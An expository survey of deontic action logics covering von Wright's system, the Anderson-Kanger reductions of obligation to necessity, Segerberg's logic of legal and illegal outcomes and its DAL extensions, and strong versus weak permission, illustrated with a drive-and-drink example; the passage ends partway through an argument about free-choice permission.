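# Deontic action logics: permitted events in each world and the reduction of deontic operators to modal formulae

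## Actions, events and permission in logic

Deontic logic studies reasoning about obligation, permission and prohibition, which we express with words like "must", "may" and "forbidden". The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright established it as a field of symbolic logic in 1951, and computer scientists later used it to describe how programs and their users ought to behave, rather than how they actually behave. Deontic action logics apply these concepts to actions, such as driving a car or writing to a memory location.

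Deontic action logics differ in how they treat the permission of an action in a given situation. Some treat it as a separate fact, which a description of the situation has to list beside its other facts. Others define it by where the action leads, for instance as the possibility of doing the action without ending in a violation. Trypuz and Kulicki (2009) sort the literature along this line in *A systematics of deontic action logics based on Boolean algebra*. Some logicians define the deontic operators (the symbols for "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden") using operators for actions and a notion of violation, while others take at least some deontic operators as primitive.

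Reducing deontic operators to modal formulae allows the use of proof methods from a well-understood logic of actions. One reason to specify the permitted events in each world separately is practical. Castro (2009), in *Deontic Action Logics for Specification and Analysis of Fault-Tolerance*, points out that in a faulty computer system a permitted step may carry an earlier violation forward until a recovery action repairs it. The condition of the system after a step is then a poor guide to whether the step was permitted.

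Both ways of thinking are current. In the logic that Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, proposes for several agents with incomplete knowledge, every possible outcome has a numerical value, and an agent ought to choose the action with the highest average value over the outcomes that the agent cannot rule out. One application is a well-known puzzle about ten miners trapped in one of two shafts, nobody knows which. Blocking the right shaft against a flood saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. If value counts survivors, blocking a shaft averages five and blocking neither gives nine, so the agent ought to block neither. The obligation comes entirely from outcomes. In *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025), by contrast, the model simply labels some of the actions open to each agent as allowed,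 always at least one, and the agent ought to perform one of those. (STIT logics are logics of agents "seeing to it that" something is the case.)

### Worlds and transitions

Models for these logics start from a set of worlds, also called states. A world is one possible condition of the system and determines which basic propositions are true. A transition is a step from one world to another, labelled with what happened. An event specifies exactly which actions occur together in a single step and which do not occur.

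In the running example, a person in a starting world, *start*, has two primitive actions available, drive and drink, and does at least one of them. The three possible events are therefore driving only, drinking only, and doing both. Driving takes the person home, whether drunk or sober. The only norm forbids doing both.

| Event | Leads from *start* to | Status in *start* |
|---|---|---|
| drive only | *home* | permitted |
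| drink only | *bar* | permitted |
| both | *home* | forbidden |

Logicians describe where actions lead in the notation of propositional dynamic logic (PDL), which Fischer and Ladner defined in 1979 for reasoning about computer programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Dynamic Logic* explains that the "box" formula [α]φ means that every execution of α from the present state leads to a state where φ is true. The "diamond" formula ⟨α⟩φ means that some execution does. In terms of events, [α]φ is true in a world w exactly when φ is true in every world that an event of type α leads to from w, and ⟨α⟩φ abbreviates ¬[α]¬φ. If α cannot be done in w, [α]φ is true there for every φ, because α has no outcome in which φ is false.

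Let "home" also stand for the proposition that the person is at home. In *start*, [drive]home is true. The formula [drink]home is false, because the event drink only ends at the bar, but ⟨drink⟩home is true, because the event both ends at home. The events drive only and both end in the same world, so the same statements are true after each. The example is designed this way to show that no statement about the destination alone can separate driving sober from driving drunk, although the norm does separate them.

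### What ought to be and what one ought to do

For several decades most deontic logicians applied their operators to propositions. In standard deontic logic, the most studied system, Oφ is true in a world w when φ holds in every world that is acceptable relative to w. Such norms concern states of affairs, and logicians call them "ought to be" norms to distinguish them from "ought to do" norms, which concern actions.

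*Deontic Action Logics* (Areces, Cassano and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways to express in standard deontic logic that John must not be intoxicated at the wheel. One can write that if John is at the wheel, then it ought to be that he is sober; that it ought to be that if he is at the wheel, he is sober; or that it ought to be that he is at the wheel and sober, which oddly requires him to be at the wheel. Deontic logicians have debated at length which is right. If the operators apply to actions instead, the rule is F(drive ⊓ drink), where F means "forbidden" and ⊓ joins two actions into the single action of doing both.

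The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) reports a counterexample by the philosopher John Horty to the view that what people ought to do is whatever it ought to be that they do, which would derive the second kind of norm from the first. An agent with five dollars can gamble, either winning five more or losing everything, or can decline and keep the five. If worlds with more money are better, the agent gambles and wins in the best worlds, so it ought to be that the agent gambles. But we would not conclude that the agent ought to gamble, since the choice does not settle the result. Some critics reply that the problem lies in the standard way of interpreting O, and others that similar cases arise with no agent involved.

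Defining "forbidden" by the states that result from an action turns a norm on actions into a fact about states.

### Action terms and atoms

Castro and Kulicki, in *Deontic Logics based on Boolean Algebra*, suggest thinking of driving as the set of all the ways in which one may drive: fast, slow and so on. An action term, that is, an expression for a type of action, then denotes a set of events. In the example drive denotes {drive only, both} and drink denotes {drink only, both}. Three operations build further terms:

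- Choice, α ⊔ β, is the union of the two sets, so that drive ⊔ drink contains all three events.
- Joint action, α ⊓ β, is the intersection, so that drive ⊓ drink contains only the event both.
- The complement, −α, contains the events that are not in α. It means doing something other than α, and −drive contains only the event drink only.

These operations obey the laws of Boolean algebra, which also govern "or", "and" and "not" in ordinary logic. For example, −(α ⊓ β) is the same action as −α ⊔ −β. With three events, there are eight sets of events and so eight types of action, including the impossible action, which contains no events, and the universal action, which contains all three.

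Atoms are the smallest types that are still possible. An atom is an action term that specifies, for every primitive action, whether it occurs. Here drive ⊓ −drink, drink ⊓ −drive and drive ⊓ drink are atoms, and each denotes one event. The term −drive ⊓ −drink denotes nothing because the person is assumed to do at least one of the two; otherwise it would be a fourth atom. Castro and Maibaum (2014), in *Automated Reasoning over Deontic Action Logics with Finite Vocabularies*, allow only finitely many primitive actions and require each atom to denote at most one event. Their language can therefore name every event individually. To distinguish driving fast from driving slowly, a modeller has to add a primitive action.

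PDL has no events of this kind. A program in PDL denotes a relation, a set of pairs of worlds that each give a possible start and end. In the example, drive contains only the pair (*start*, *home*), and drink contains (*start*, *bar*) and (*start*, *home*). Every pair in drive is also in drink, so driving without drinking, drive ⊓ −drink, is empty. This wrongly implies that nobody can drive home sober.

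Complement raises another difficulty for relations. If −α contains every pair of worlds outside α, it includes pairs that no action in the system connects. Castro argues that this absolute complement is unsuitable for specifying computer systems and prefers a relative complement, which contains only steps the system can take. Logics differ in which complement they use, and therefore in what counts as "doing something else".

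### Strong and weak permission

"You may drive" can express strong or weak permission. Strong permission, P(α), holds in a world when every event of type α is permitted there. Weak permission, Pw(α), holds when at least one event of type α is permitted there. The table lists which events are permitted, and the report later explains how a model records this formally.

In *start*, P(drive) is false because one way of driving, doing it while drinking, is forbidden. Pw(drive) is true because driving without drinking is permitted. The same holds for drink. P(drive ⊓ −drink) is true, and so is F(drive ⊓ drink) if α is forbidden when no event of type α is permitted. On this reading, F(α) is the negation of Pw(α) and is much stronger than the negation of P(α). In the example, driving is neither strongly permitted nor forbidden. Some logics further weaken the connection between permission and prohibition.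 Areces and colleagues describe models with one set of permitted events and another of forbidden events, in which an event may belong to neither.

Strong permission passes down to more specific actions. If drinking is strongly permitted, then so is drinking while driving, as Castro and Kulicki note, and this is why a careful legislator would not strongly permit drinking. Weak permission passes up to more general actions, so if driving sober is weakly permitted, driving is too. The strong permission P(α ⊔ β) is true exactly when P(α) and P(β) both are, which matches the usual sense of an offer of tea or coffee, where the guest may pick either. The weak permission Pw(α ⊔ β) requires only that one of the two actions be weakly permitted. An impossible action such as −drive ⊓ −drink has no instances, and therefore no forbidden ones, so it is strongly but not weakly permitted.

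On one common definition, α is obligatory when −α is forbidden. In *start*, the person is then obliged not to both drink and drive, but is not obliged to drive, because the alternative, drinking only, is permitted. Castro and Kulicki survey several rival definitions, each with its own odd consequences.

P resembles the box in that both involve "every", and Pw resembles the diamond in that both involve "some". Castro and Maibaum note this likeness, but also that [α]φ concerns the worlds that events of type α lead to, whereas P(α) concerns the transitions themselves. The dispute over reduction is about whether this difference can be eliminated.

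### Three senses of reduction

A reduction replaces deontic operators with formulae that contain only ordinary modal operators, such as box and diamond, and perhaps one added symbol. Claims of reduction differ greatly in strength, so later sections state the sense in which each reduction succeeds or fails.

The most modest kind of reduction adds a symbol to the language and uses it to define the deontic operators. One might introduce a constant V, true exactly in the worlds where someone has broken a norm, and let F(α), "α is forbidden", abbreviate [α]V. Since F had no earlier meaning, the definition cannot be wrong about its meaning. One can still check whether the resulting laws are acceptable and whether V brings the normative content back in under another name.

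A truth-preserving translation starts from a language in which the operator already has a meaning, and it must turn each formula into one without the operator that is true in exactly the same worlds of the same models. Choice in PDL is a simple case. The formula [α ⊔ β]φ is equivalent to [α]φ ∧ [β]φ in every world of every model, so the first can be rewritten as the second. Such a law does not always make an operator dispensable. PDL also has tests, programs that proceed if a formula is true and fail otherwise. A similar law removes a test that stands alone inside a box, but Berman and Paterson proved in 1981 that tests cannot be eliminated in general, by finding a formula with a test inside a loop that is not equivalent to any test-free formula.

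A satisfiability-preserving translation guarantees only that the original formula is true somewhere in some model if and only if its translation is, and the two models may differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account of PDL gives an example, the extension of PDL with a converse operator for running a program backwards. The extended language can state that some step of program π leads into the present world. Take a model with one π-step, from x to y, and another with a single world y′ and no steps, where y and y′ agree on all basic propositions. The statement is true at y and false at y′. Every ordinary PDL formula has the same value at both, because it concerns only the present world and the worlds reachable from it, and no steps lead out of either. So no PDL formula is equivalent to the statement, and no truth-preserving translation exists. In 1996, however, De Giacomo gave a mapping from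 the extended language into PDL that preserves satisfiability and makes formulae only moderately longer.

A satisfiability-preserving translation is enough to check whether a set of norms is consistent or whether a formula is a theorem, because a formula is a theorem exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. Determining whether driving is currently permitted in a particular system requires a truth-preserving translation. In the drive-and-drink example, a satisfiability-preserving translation could replace *home* with two worlds, one reached sober and one reached drunk, and express the norm as a statement about the destination. A truth-preserving translation must use the model's single *home*.

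## Early reductions of obligation to necessity, 1951 to 1967

Modern deontic logic began with von Wright's *Deontic Logic* (1951), which leaves permission undefined and applies it to types of act, such as theft or smoking, rather than to individual thefts. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if its negation is forbidden. An agent performs the negation of an act exactly when they do not perform the act itself, so the negation of repaying a loan is not repaying it.

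Von Wright writes P for permission, but his notion is weak permission, Pw. His example is a reading room, where speaking loudly or smoking is permitted if and only if at least one of the two is. In the notation for actions, his three principles are:

- Deontic Distribution: Pw(α ⊔ β) is true exactly when Pw(α) or Pw(β) is.
- Permission: for every α, either Pw(α) or Pw(−α).
- Deontic Contingency: the act α ⊔ −α, which everyone always performs, is not necessarily obligatory, and the contradictory act α ⊓ −α is not necessarily forbidden.

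Even if two acts are each permitted, doing both may be forbidden. For example, a person may be free to promise a gift and free not to give it, yet forbidden to promise it and not give it. But every act built from n primitive acts is a choice between some of their 2ⁿ atoms, so by Distribution a list of the permitted atoms settles the status of every act. A truth table over the atoms then decides whether a formula is a law. For two primitive acts, the table has fifteen rows, because the Principle of Permission excludes the row in which all four atoms are forbidden. Von Wright excluded this case because it would make acts both obligatory and forbidden, which he thought was contrary to ordinary language, though he did not think it obvious that forbidding every way of acting is illogical.

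The Principle of Contingency matters less than it seems to. Any act β is the same act as β ⊔ (α ⊓ −α), so by Distribution a code that permits a contradictory act permits every act and makes none obligatory. Hilpinen and McNamara (2012), in their historical survey *Deontic Logic*, observe that the principle adds only these empty codes to those otherwise allowed, and that many logicians found the difference too small to matter.

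### From acts to propositions

Von Wright used the same symbols for "not", "and" and "or" with acts as with sentences, and remarked that this would not easily lead to confusion, but the two uses follow different grammatical rules. "Smoking" is a predicate of individual acts and is neither true nor false by itself. The system therefore has no formula for "if someone smokes, smoking is permitted", or for an obligation that something be obligatory. It also cannot express conditional norms such as "if you have broken the window, you ought to pay".

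Reading the letters as propositions removes these limits without changing the notation. Hilpinen and McNamara trace this shift to the logician Arthur Prior's work of 1955. Von Wright later made the same shift in *Deontic Logics* (1967), where he restates his 1951 system with letters for "proposition-like" entities and suggests reading O as "it is obligatory to see to it that".

Standard deontic logic results if one also drops the Principle of Contingency. With Pw(p) as an abbreviation for ¬O(¬p), it adds two axioms and a rule to propositional logic:

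- O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q))
- O(p) → Pw(p): what is obligatory is permitted.
- If p is a theorem, so is O(p).

The rule makes every logical truth obligatory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians accept it mostly for convenience, because it makes the system one of the normal modal logics, the most studied family of logics of necessity.

### The reductions of Anderson and Kanger

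Once O behaves like a kind of necessity operator, one can ask whether it is ordinary necessity plus something else. Leibniz had already called the obligatory what is necessary for a good person to do. The American logician Alan Ross Anderson, in 1956, and the Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger, in 1957, independently turned this idea into formal definitions. They used □ for "necessarily" and one new constant:

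- Anderson: O(p) is □(¬p → V), where V means, roughly, that a norm has been broken.
- Kanger: O(p) is □(Q → p), where Q means that all norms are met.

If Q is ¬V, the definitions are equivalent, since ¬p → V and ¬V → p are contrapositives. Under either definition, p is permitted, written Pw(p), when p can be true without any norm being broken.

The reduction needs only one axiom of modal logic, K, which is □(p → q) → (□p → □q), and the rule that every theorem is necessary. Its only assumption about norms is ¬□V, which means that a violation is avoidable. The first axiom of standard deontic logic follows from these in three steps.

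1. Suppose ¬(p → q) → V and ¬p → V, and suppose that q is false. If p is true, then p → q is false, so V. If p is false, then V again. Hence ¬q → V.
2. This argument uses only propositional logic, so (¬(p → q) → V) → ((¬p → V) → (¬q → V)) is a theorem, and therefore necessary.
3. Two uses of K distribute the box over the arrows and give □(¬(p → q) → V) → (□(¬p → V) → □(¬q → V)), which is O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)).

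The proof that what is obligatory is permitted is where avoidability comes in.

1. Suppose that O(p) is true and Pw(p) is false. Then O(¬p) is true as well.
2. By definition, □(¬p → V) and □(p → V).
3. Either p or ¬p is true in any situation, so V follows in every case. By K, □V.
4. This contradicts ¬□V, so O(p) → Pw(p).

Hilpinen and McNamara state exactly how much deontic logic the reduction yields. A formula whose only modal operators are deontic is a theorem of standard deontic logic if and only if replacing each O by its definition gives a theorem of K with ¬□V. Adding the axiom T, □p → p (whatever is necessary is true), yields standard deontic logic plus O(O(p) → p), which says that it ought to be that what ought to be is so. By T, O(p) implies ¬p → V, so V is true whenever O(p) is true and p is false. Since this is a theorem, it is necessary, and by the definition of O its necessity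 is equivalent to O(O(p) → p).

Reading V as "a norm has been broken" gives good reason to accept T. Without T, O(p) can be true while p and V are both false in the same world, because the box may range only over other worlds. A model of standard deontic logic becomes a model of the reduction if □ ranges over the acceptable worlds and V is false everywhere. V then makes no difference, and □ just means obligation. So either the "necessity" in the reduction is not ordinary necessity or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes, standard deontic logic is too weak for the reduction.

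The reduction also has theorems that standard deontic logic cannot express, because they mix deontic and modal operators. One is O(p) → ◇p, which means that if p is obligatory, then p is possible. Another is □(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)), which means that if p necessarily implies q and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory.

### What the violation constant means

Anderson's first version of the constant was a penalty. In Smiley's account in *Relative necessity*, an act is forbidden if committing it entails an unspecified sanction, and obligatory if omitting it does. But many people break norms and escape punishment, so the connection between violation and sanction is hardly necessary. Lobovikov, in *A New (Non-andersonian) Attitude to Reducing the Deontic Modalities to a Combination*, concludes that Anderson's system describes a desirable legal order, in which punishment is inevitable, rather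 than the actual one.

Reading V as liability to a sanction avoids this objection, because an undetected thief is still liable. But being liable to punishment may just mean that others are permitted to punish the person, and then the definition of permission uses permission. On a third reading, V means that someone has broken a norm. This makes the necessary connection obvious, but the definition is more plainly circular, since someone breaks a norm by failing to do what is obligatory.

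Kanger's constant presents a similar choice of reading. He read it as "what morality prescribes", which already contains the idea of a requirement. One could instead read it as "circumstances are ideal", but ideal circumstances may include heroic generosity, which is admirable without being a duty, and the definition would make it obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a way out: perhaps one can fall short of a mere ideal but not violate it, so that "violation" picks out real requirements without mentioning obligation. I see no reason to think that this removes the normative content of V, since somebody still has to say which shortfalls are violations. The theorems hold on every reading, but the reading determines whether the reduction explains obligation or only reorganises it around a single normative proposition.

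### Relevant implication

Defining O(p) as □(¬p → V) also makes every necessary truth obligatory, because □p → O(p) is a theorem. If p cannot be false, ¬p is false in every possible situation, so ¬p → V is true in all of them. It is therefore obligatory that seven is prime, although nobody could incur a penalty through its not being prime. Anderson meant his definition to connect a failure with its bad consequence, but under strict implication, □(p → q), an impossible proposition implies everything.

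In 1967 Anderson replaced strict implication with relevant implication, which requires the antecedent to bear on the consequent. *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems* (Lokhorst 2008) adds V to the relevant logic R and defines O(p) as ¬p → V, where the arrow is relevant implication. In R, an implication between two formulae with no basic proposition in common is never a theorem, so a statement about prime numbers does not provably imply V.

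Relevant implication still allows some odd inferences. The Danish jurist Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 that if one ought to mail a letter, it seems to follow that one ought to mail it or burn it. This is still derivable because p relevantly implies "p or q", and relevant implication allows contraposition and chaining. Doing neither implies not mailing the letter, which implies V.

### Objections to the reduction

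Medieval logicians already had counterexamples to the principle that whatever an obligatory act necessarily implies is also obligatory. A sinner ought to repent, and one can repent of a sin only if one has sinned, but it does not follow that one ought to have sinned. A defender can reply that O(p) means only that p is true in every possible situation without a violation. If someone has already sinned, the sin is part of every such situation, and calling it obligatory is not advice to sin. The reply is consistent, but it means that O does not always express what a person should do. Von Wright considered a comparable defence of the inference about the letter, and wrote that he had never quite managed to be pleased with it.

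Another objection is that, with a single constant, p is either forbidden or permitted, so the closure principle, that whatever is not forbidden is permitted, becomes a truth of logic. Von Wright doubted that the principle is true by the meaning of the words, and compared it to the legal maxim *nullum crimen sine lege*, no crime without a law. One can keep the reduction by reading Pw as only the absence of a prohibition, but an explicit permission from a lawgiver then needs another symbol.

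It is also hard to say which situations the box should range over. If □ is logical necessity, which obeys □p → □□p, then O(p) implies □O(p), so every obligation exists necessarily. But traffic rules clearly need not have existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the box could range over worlds that share the present world's past and differ only in their future. The same norms are then in force in all of them, and Q can mean that the future satisfies all current obligations. This also avoids a problem with past offences. If V meant that someone had ever broken a norm, V would be unavoidable after the first offence, and every proposition and its negation would both be obligatory.

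However, the reduction then depends on an open future. If determinism is true, only one future is possible, so everything that happens is necessary and, by □p → O(p), obligatory. No one ever breaks a norm either, because any violation would be unavoidable, and the reduction assumes that violations are always avoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this problem as "deontic collapse". A determinist who wants the reduction needs a notion of necessity that covers futures that will not happen, but only those with the same norms.

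### Obligations with named agents

Neither V nor Q identifies who has broken a norm. Frijters, Meheus and Van De Putte argue in *Reasoning with rules and rights* (2021) that a general traffic rule, such as drivers' duty to yield to anyone coming from their right, requires a logic that specifies who has an obligation and to whom they owe it. Stef Frijters extended the reduction to such logics in a paper for *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2023), edited by Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues.

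Frijters replaces the constant Q with predicates. Q(a) means that a is a good person, or that a has met all of a's obligations. Q(a, b) means that a has not wronged b. "It is obligatory for a that p" becomes □(Q(a) → p), which is closer to Leibniz than Kanger's version. "a owes it to b that p" becomes □(Q(a, b) → p). Quantifiers can then be used to define rights. For example, a has a right to vote if and only if everyone else owes it to a not to prevent a from voting.

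A formula of the basic logic with named agents is a theorem exactly when its translation is a theorem of a first-order modal logic with one ordinary box. The proof is difficult because different agents may have different acceptable worlds, while the single box reaches the same worlds for every agent. Frijters therefore copies every world once for each agent and once for each ordered pair of agents, so with two agents, two worlds become twelve. The box reaches the copy of a world labelled a whenever that world is acceptable for a, and Q(a) is true only in copies labelled a. The formula □(Q(a) → p) therefore requires p at exactly the worlds acceptable for a. Because the construction changes the model, the translation preserves theoremhood and satisfiability but not the original worlds.

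Stronger logics of obligation correspond to stronger assumptions about the predicates or the box:

| Principle for obligations | Assumption in the reduced logic |
|---|---|
| What is obligatory for a is permitted for a | It is possible that Q(a) |
| What a owes to b is obligatory for a | Q(a) implies Q(a, b) |
| It is obligatory for a that a's obligations are met, and likewise for what a owes to b | □p → p |

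The reduced language can also express more than the original. For example, □(p → Q(a)) means that p is enough to make agent a good. Frijters, in *An Andersonian-Kangerian Reduction of Term-Modal S5*, reports that outside deontic logic the method does not seem to work for operators that imply truth, such as "a knows that p", which implies p. This does not affect obligations, which are often unfulfilled. Whether the predicates are themselves deontic is still open to dispute, and Frijters grants that if Q(a) means that a fulfils all obligations, the analysis explains obligations in terms of obligations.

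In all these reductions, obligations apply to propositions, and V or Q is true or false of a whole world. In the drive-and-drink example, V therefore cannot distinguish the sober journey to *home* from the drunk one. Segerberg made acts the objects of permission again in 1982, and Meyer in 1988 kept V but evaluated it in the worlds to which actions lead.

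## Segerberg's logic of legal and illegal outcomes, 1982

While most deontic logicians came to apply norms to propositions, a few continued to apply them to actions. In 1953 Jerzy Kalinowski gave each basic action one of three values: good, neutral or bad. Bad actions are forbidden, the others are permitted, and the good ones are also obligatory. Fisher added rules for combined actions in 1961. Kulicki and Trypuz's *How to build a deontic action logic* sets out the resulting tables, in which doing two things together is bad if either is bad, neutral if both are neutral, and good otherwise. The status of a compound action therefore depends only on the status of its parts. Since combining two permitted actions always gives a permitted action, drunk driving cannot be forbidden unless driving or drinking is itself forbidden.

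In 1982 the logician Krister Segerberg, in *A Deontic Logic of Action*, assigned legality to the single outcomes of actions instead, and let the status of every action, simple or compound, follow from its outcomes. A model has a set U of possible outcomes and two subsets, Leg (the legal outcomes) and Ill (the illegal ones). The subsets may not overlap, but some outcomes may belong to neither. Each action term denotes a set of outcomes, and choice, joint action and complement work as before. The constant 0 stands for the impossible action and 1 for the universal action. Three kinds of basic formula then have truth conditions:

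- α = β is true if α and β denote the same set of outcomes.
- P(α) is true if every outcome of α is in Leg.
- F(α) is true if every outcome of α is in Ill.

P is therefore strong permission, and permission and prohibition are separate notions, neither of which is the negation of the other.

In the drive-and-drink example, U contains the three events. Driving only and drinking only are in Leg, and doing both is in Ill. Driving is again neither permitted nor forbidden, because one of its events is in Leg and the other in Ill. Drinking and the universal action also have events in both sets, so three of the eight types of action have no status. Three possible actions are permitted: driving without drinking, drinking without driving, and the choice between these two. The only possible action that is forbidden is doing both. The impossible action is both permitted and forbidden because it has no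 outcomes.

The outcomes in the example have to be events, although the word "outcome" suggests the world in which an action ends. If they were worlds, *home* would have to be both legal and illegal. Segerberg's mathematics works for either reading, since U can be any set, and if outcomes are worlds, Ill plays the same role as the violation constant V. The later dispute over reduction is partly about which reading a specification needs.

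### The axioms and the ideal of permitted actions

The axiom system consists of the laws of Boolean algebra for action terms, the laws of equality, propositional logic, and three deontic axioms. The only rule of inference is modus ponens, which derives B from A and A → B.

- F(α ⊔ β) ↔ F(α) ∧ F(β)
- P(α ⊔ β) ↔ P(α) ∧ P(β)
- α = 0 ↔ F(α) ∧ P(α)

The axioms for P make the permitted actions an ideal. An ideal of a Boolean algebra is a non-empty collection that is closed under choice (if it contains α and β, it contains α ⊔ β) and under specialisation (if it contains α, it contains every more specific action). Closure under choice is the right-to-left half of the axiom for P. Closure under specialisation follows from the left-to-right half. If P(α) is true and β is a more specific version of α, then α ⊔ β is the same action as α, so P(α ⊔ β) is true and the axiom gives P(β). The collection is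 not empty, because it contains the impossible action.

The forbidden actions form an ideal for the same reasons. By the third axiom, the two ideals share only the impossible action, so no possible action is both permitted and forbidden.

### Why the axioms are complete

Segerberg proved that a formula A follows from a set of formulas Γ by the axioms exactly when A is true in every model in which all of Γ is true. The hard direction is to show that whenever A does not follow from Γ, we can build a model in which all of Γ is true and A is false.

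1. Extend Γ to a maximal consistent set Σ that does not contain A. Σ contains every formula or its negation, so it gives a complete description of one situation.
2. Treat two action terms α and β as the same action if the formula α = β is in Σ. The resulting actions form a Boolean algebra. Call an action permitted if P(α) is in Σ, and forbidden if F(α) is. By the deontic axioms, these are two ideals that share only the impossible action.
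3. The algebra still has no outcomes, so construct them. Let an outcome be an ultrafilter, a consistent and complete selection of actions: it contains exactly one of α and −α for every α, and if it contains two actions, it contains their joint performance. An outcome belongs to an action if the selection contains that action.
4. Call an outcome legal if it contains some permitted action, and illegal if it contains some forbidden one. No outcome is both. If it contained a permitted α and a forbidden β, it would contain α ⊓ β, which would be permitted and forbidden, hence impossible, and no ultrafilter contains the impossible action.

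It remains to show that an action α whose outcomes are all legal is permitted according to Σ. Each outcome of α contains some permitted action, but different outcomes may contain different ones, perhaps infinitely many in all. A theorem of Marshall Stone implies that finitely many of these permitted actions cover all the outcomes of α. The choice between those finitely many actions is permitted because the ideal is closed under choice. Since α is a more specific version of that choice, α is permitted too.

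### What is not forbidden

These models do not require every outcome to be legal or illegal. Segerberg calls a normative system closed if it obeys the closure principle, that whatever is not forbidden is permitted, and open otherwise. He showed that adding the condition that Leg and Ill together exhaust U does not turn the open logic into a closed one, because exactly the same formulas follow.

The proof replaces each outcome with two copies, which keep its status if it was legal or illegal. If it was neither, one copy becomes legal and the other illegal. Every action contains both copies of an outcome or neither. If the norms in the example did not cover drinking without driving, that action's one outcome would be neither legal nor illegal, so the action would be neither permitted nor forbidden. After the copying, it has one legal and one illegal outcome, so it is still neither permitted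 nor forbidden. Every outcome in the new model is either legal or illegal, but every formula keeps its truth value, because the language has no term that is guaranteed to pick out a single outcome.

The principle does matter for actions, but its simplest formulations are absurd. If F(α) ∨ P(α) held for every action, it would hold for the universal action, so either everything would be permitted or everything would be forbidden. Exempting the universal action does not help. Suppose a and b are possible but forbidden actions, and not everything is forbidden. Then −b is not forbidden, since otherwise the universal action, b ⊔ −b, would be. So −b is permitted. Now a ⊓ −b is forbidden as a way of doing a and permitted as a way of doing −b, so it is impossible. Every way of doing a is therefore a way of doing b. The converse holds by the same argument, so a and b are the same action. So at most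 one possible action could be forbidden, unless all were.

Segerberg therefore proposed the principle F(a) ∨ P(a) only for primitive actions a. But this too has a bad consequence, which Castro and Kulicki illustrate with driving and smoking. Let a and b be primitive actions that one can do together, and let a be permitted.

1. Since P(a), every way of doing a is permitted, so P(a ⊓ b).
2. Since a ⊓ b is possible and permitted, it is not forbidden.
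3. If b were forbidden, a ⊓ b would be forbidden as well, so b is not forbidden.
4. By the closure principle for primitive actions, P(b).

So if driving is permitted and one can smoke while driving, smoking is permitted. All primitive actions that can occur together must have the same status. Worse, in the running example, someone who wants to forbid drunk driving has to forbid all driving and all drinking. The principle also treats actions differently if the modeller happened to name them with a single letter. One can replace the letters in a theorem of the open logic with any action terms, but the closed logic does not allow this.

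### Closing the logic at the atoms

The argument about smoking requires two actions that overlap without being the same. Two different atoms never overlap, because one includes a primitive action that the other excludes. The solution is therefore to apply the closure principle only to atoms. Segerberg's language has no atoms, because it has infinitely many letters and any term can be made more specific by adding a letter it does not contain. If there are finitely many letters, atoms exist, and requiring F(δ) ∨ P(δ) for every atom δ gives the natural result in the example: driving only and drinking only are permitted, doing both is forbidden, and driving as such is still neither permitted nor forbidden.

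Trypuz and Kulicki mapped six systems of this kind, numbered DAL0 to DAL5. DAL0 has only Segerberg's axioms. The others add principles about closure, or the principle that at least one primitive action always occurs, which holds in the running example. The last column of the table shows whether the example is a model of the system.

| System | Principles added to Segerberg's axioms | Drive-and-drink example |
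|---|---|---|
| DAL0 | none | fits |
| DAL1 | every primitive action is permitted or forbidden | does not fit |
| DAL2 | as DAL1, and doing none of the primitive actions is also permitted or forbidden | does not fit |
| DAL3 | as DAL1, and at least one primitive action always occurs | does not fit |
| DAL4 | every atom is permitted or forbidden | fits |
| DAL5 | as DAL4, and at least one primitive action always occurs | fits |

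DAL2 has an extra clause for the atom in which no primitive action occurs, because every other atom takes its status from a primitive action it contains. Castro and Kulicki suggest that the atom without primitive actions can represent what someone other than the agent does. The two clauses together give every atom a status, so DAL2 proves everything that DAL4 proves. DAL3 is the strongest of the six. DAL1 and DAL4 are incomparable, because DAL1 does not settle the status of doing nothing and DAL4 does not settle the status of primitive actions such as driving.

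Castro and Kulicki consider DAL3 too strong to accept because it allows the smoking argument, as do DAL1 and DAL2. DAL5 is the strongest system that does not allow it, and is also the deontic core of Castro and Maibaum's logic. DAL5 requires that something on the list always occurs, but a modeller can accommodate doing nothing by adding a primitive action "skip".

Closing the atoms also makes weak permission expressible. Segerberg considered an operator, Pw, that is true of α when at least one outcome of α is legal, and proved that the open logic cannot define it. Suppose some formula did define it. In models where every outcome is legal or illegal, Pw(α) agrees with ¬F(α), so the formula would be equivalent to ¬F(α) in those models and, by the result about copying outcomes, in all models. But if every outcome of α is unsettled, α is not forbidden and Pw(α) is false. This cannot happen with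 closed atoms, so an action is then weakly permitted exactly when it is not forbidden.

### When to grant strong permission

Segerberg treated strong and weak permission as appropriate in different situations, not as rival analyses of one concept. A game illustrates when each is appropriate. Player 1 announces which sets of marbles are permitted, Player 2 chooses one of these sets, and an umpire draws a marble from it, which Player 1 keeps. Player 1 wants a white marble, which is silver, rather than a red one, which is clay, but as a friend of Player 2 also wants to permit as many sets as possible. If the umpire is friendly and draws a white marble whenever the set contains one, Player 1 can safely permit every set with at least one white marble. If the umpire is hostile, Player 1 should permit only non-empty sets in which all the marbles are white.

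The friendly umpire corresponds to weak permission and the hostile one to strong permission. So a person who grants a permission should consider who will decide the details of its use. Telling a careful friend "you may drive" is safe even though some ways of driving are forbidden. But a computer program might take any step its specification permits, so its designer can guarantee a legal outcome only with strong permission.

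### Free choice and its price

Free-choice permission leaves the choice to its recipient, like an offer of tea or coffee. Weak permission does not capture this, and even allows the inference from "you may talk to the president" to "you may talk to the president or shoot the president". Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa (1994), in *Contextual Permission*, point out that the problem can arise without the word "or". If one may fire a gun into the air, then one may, in the weak sense, fire a gun. Firing a gun is the same action as firing it into the air or firing it elsewhere, so this inference has the same form as the one about the president.

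Strong permission gives free choice and blocks both inferences. However, it creates a problem with joint actions:

1. Firing a gun is the same action as (fire ⊓ aim at the president) ⊔ (fire ⊓ −aim at the president).
2. So if P(fire), this choice is permitted.
3. By free choice, P(fire ⊓ aim at the president).

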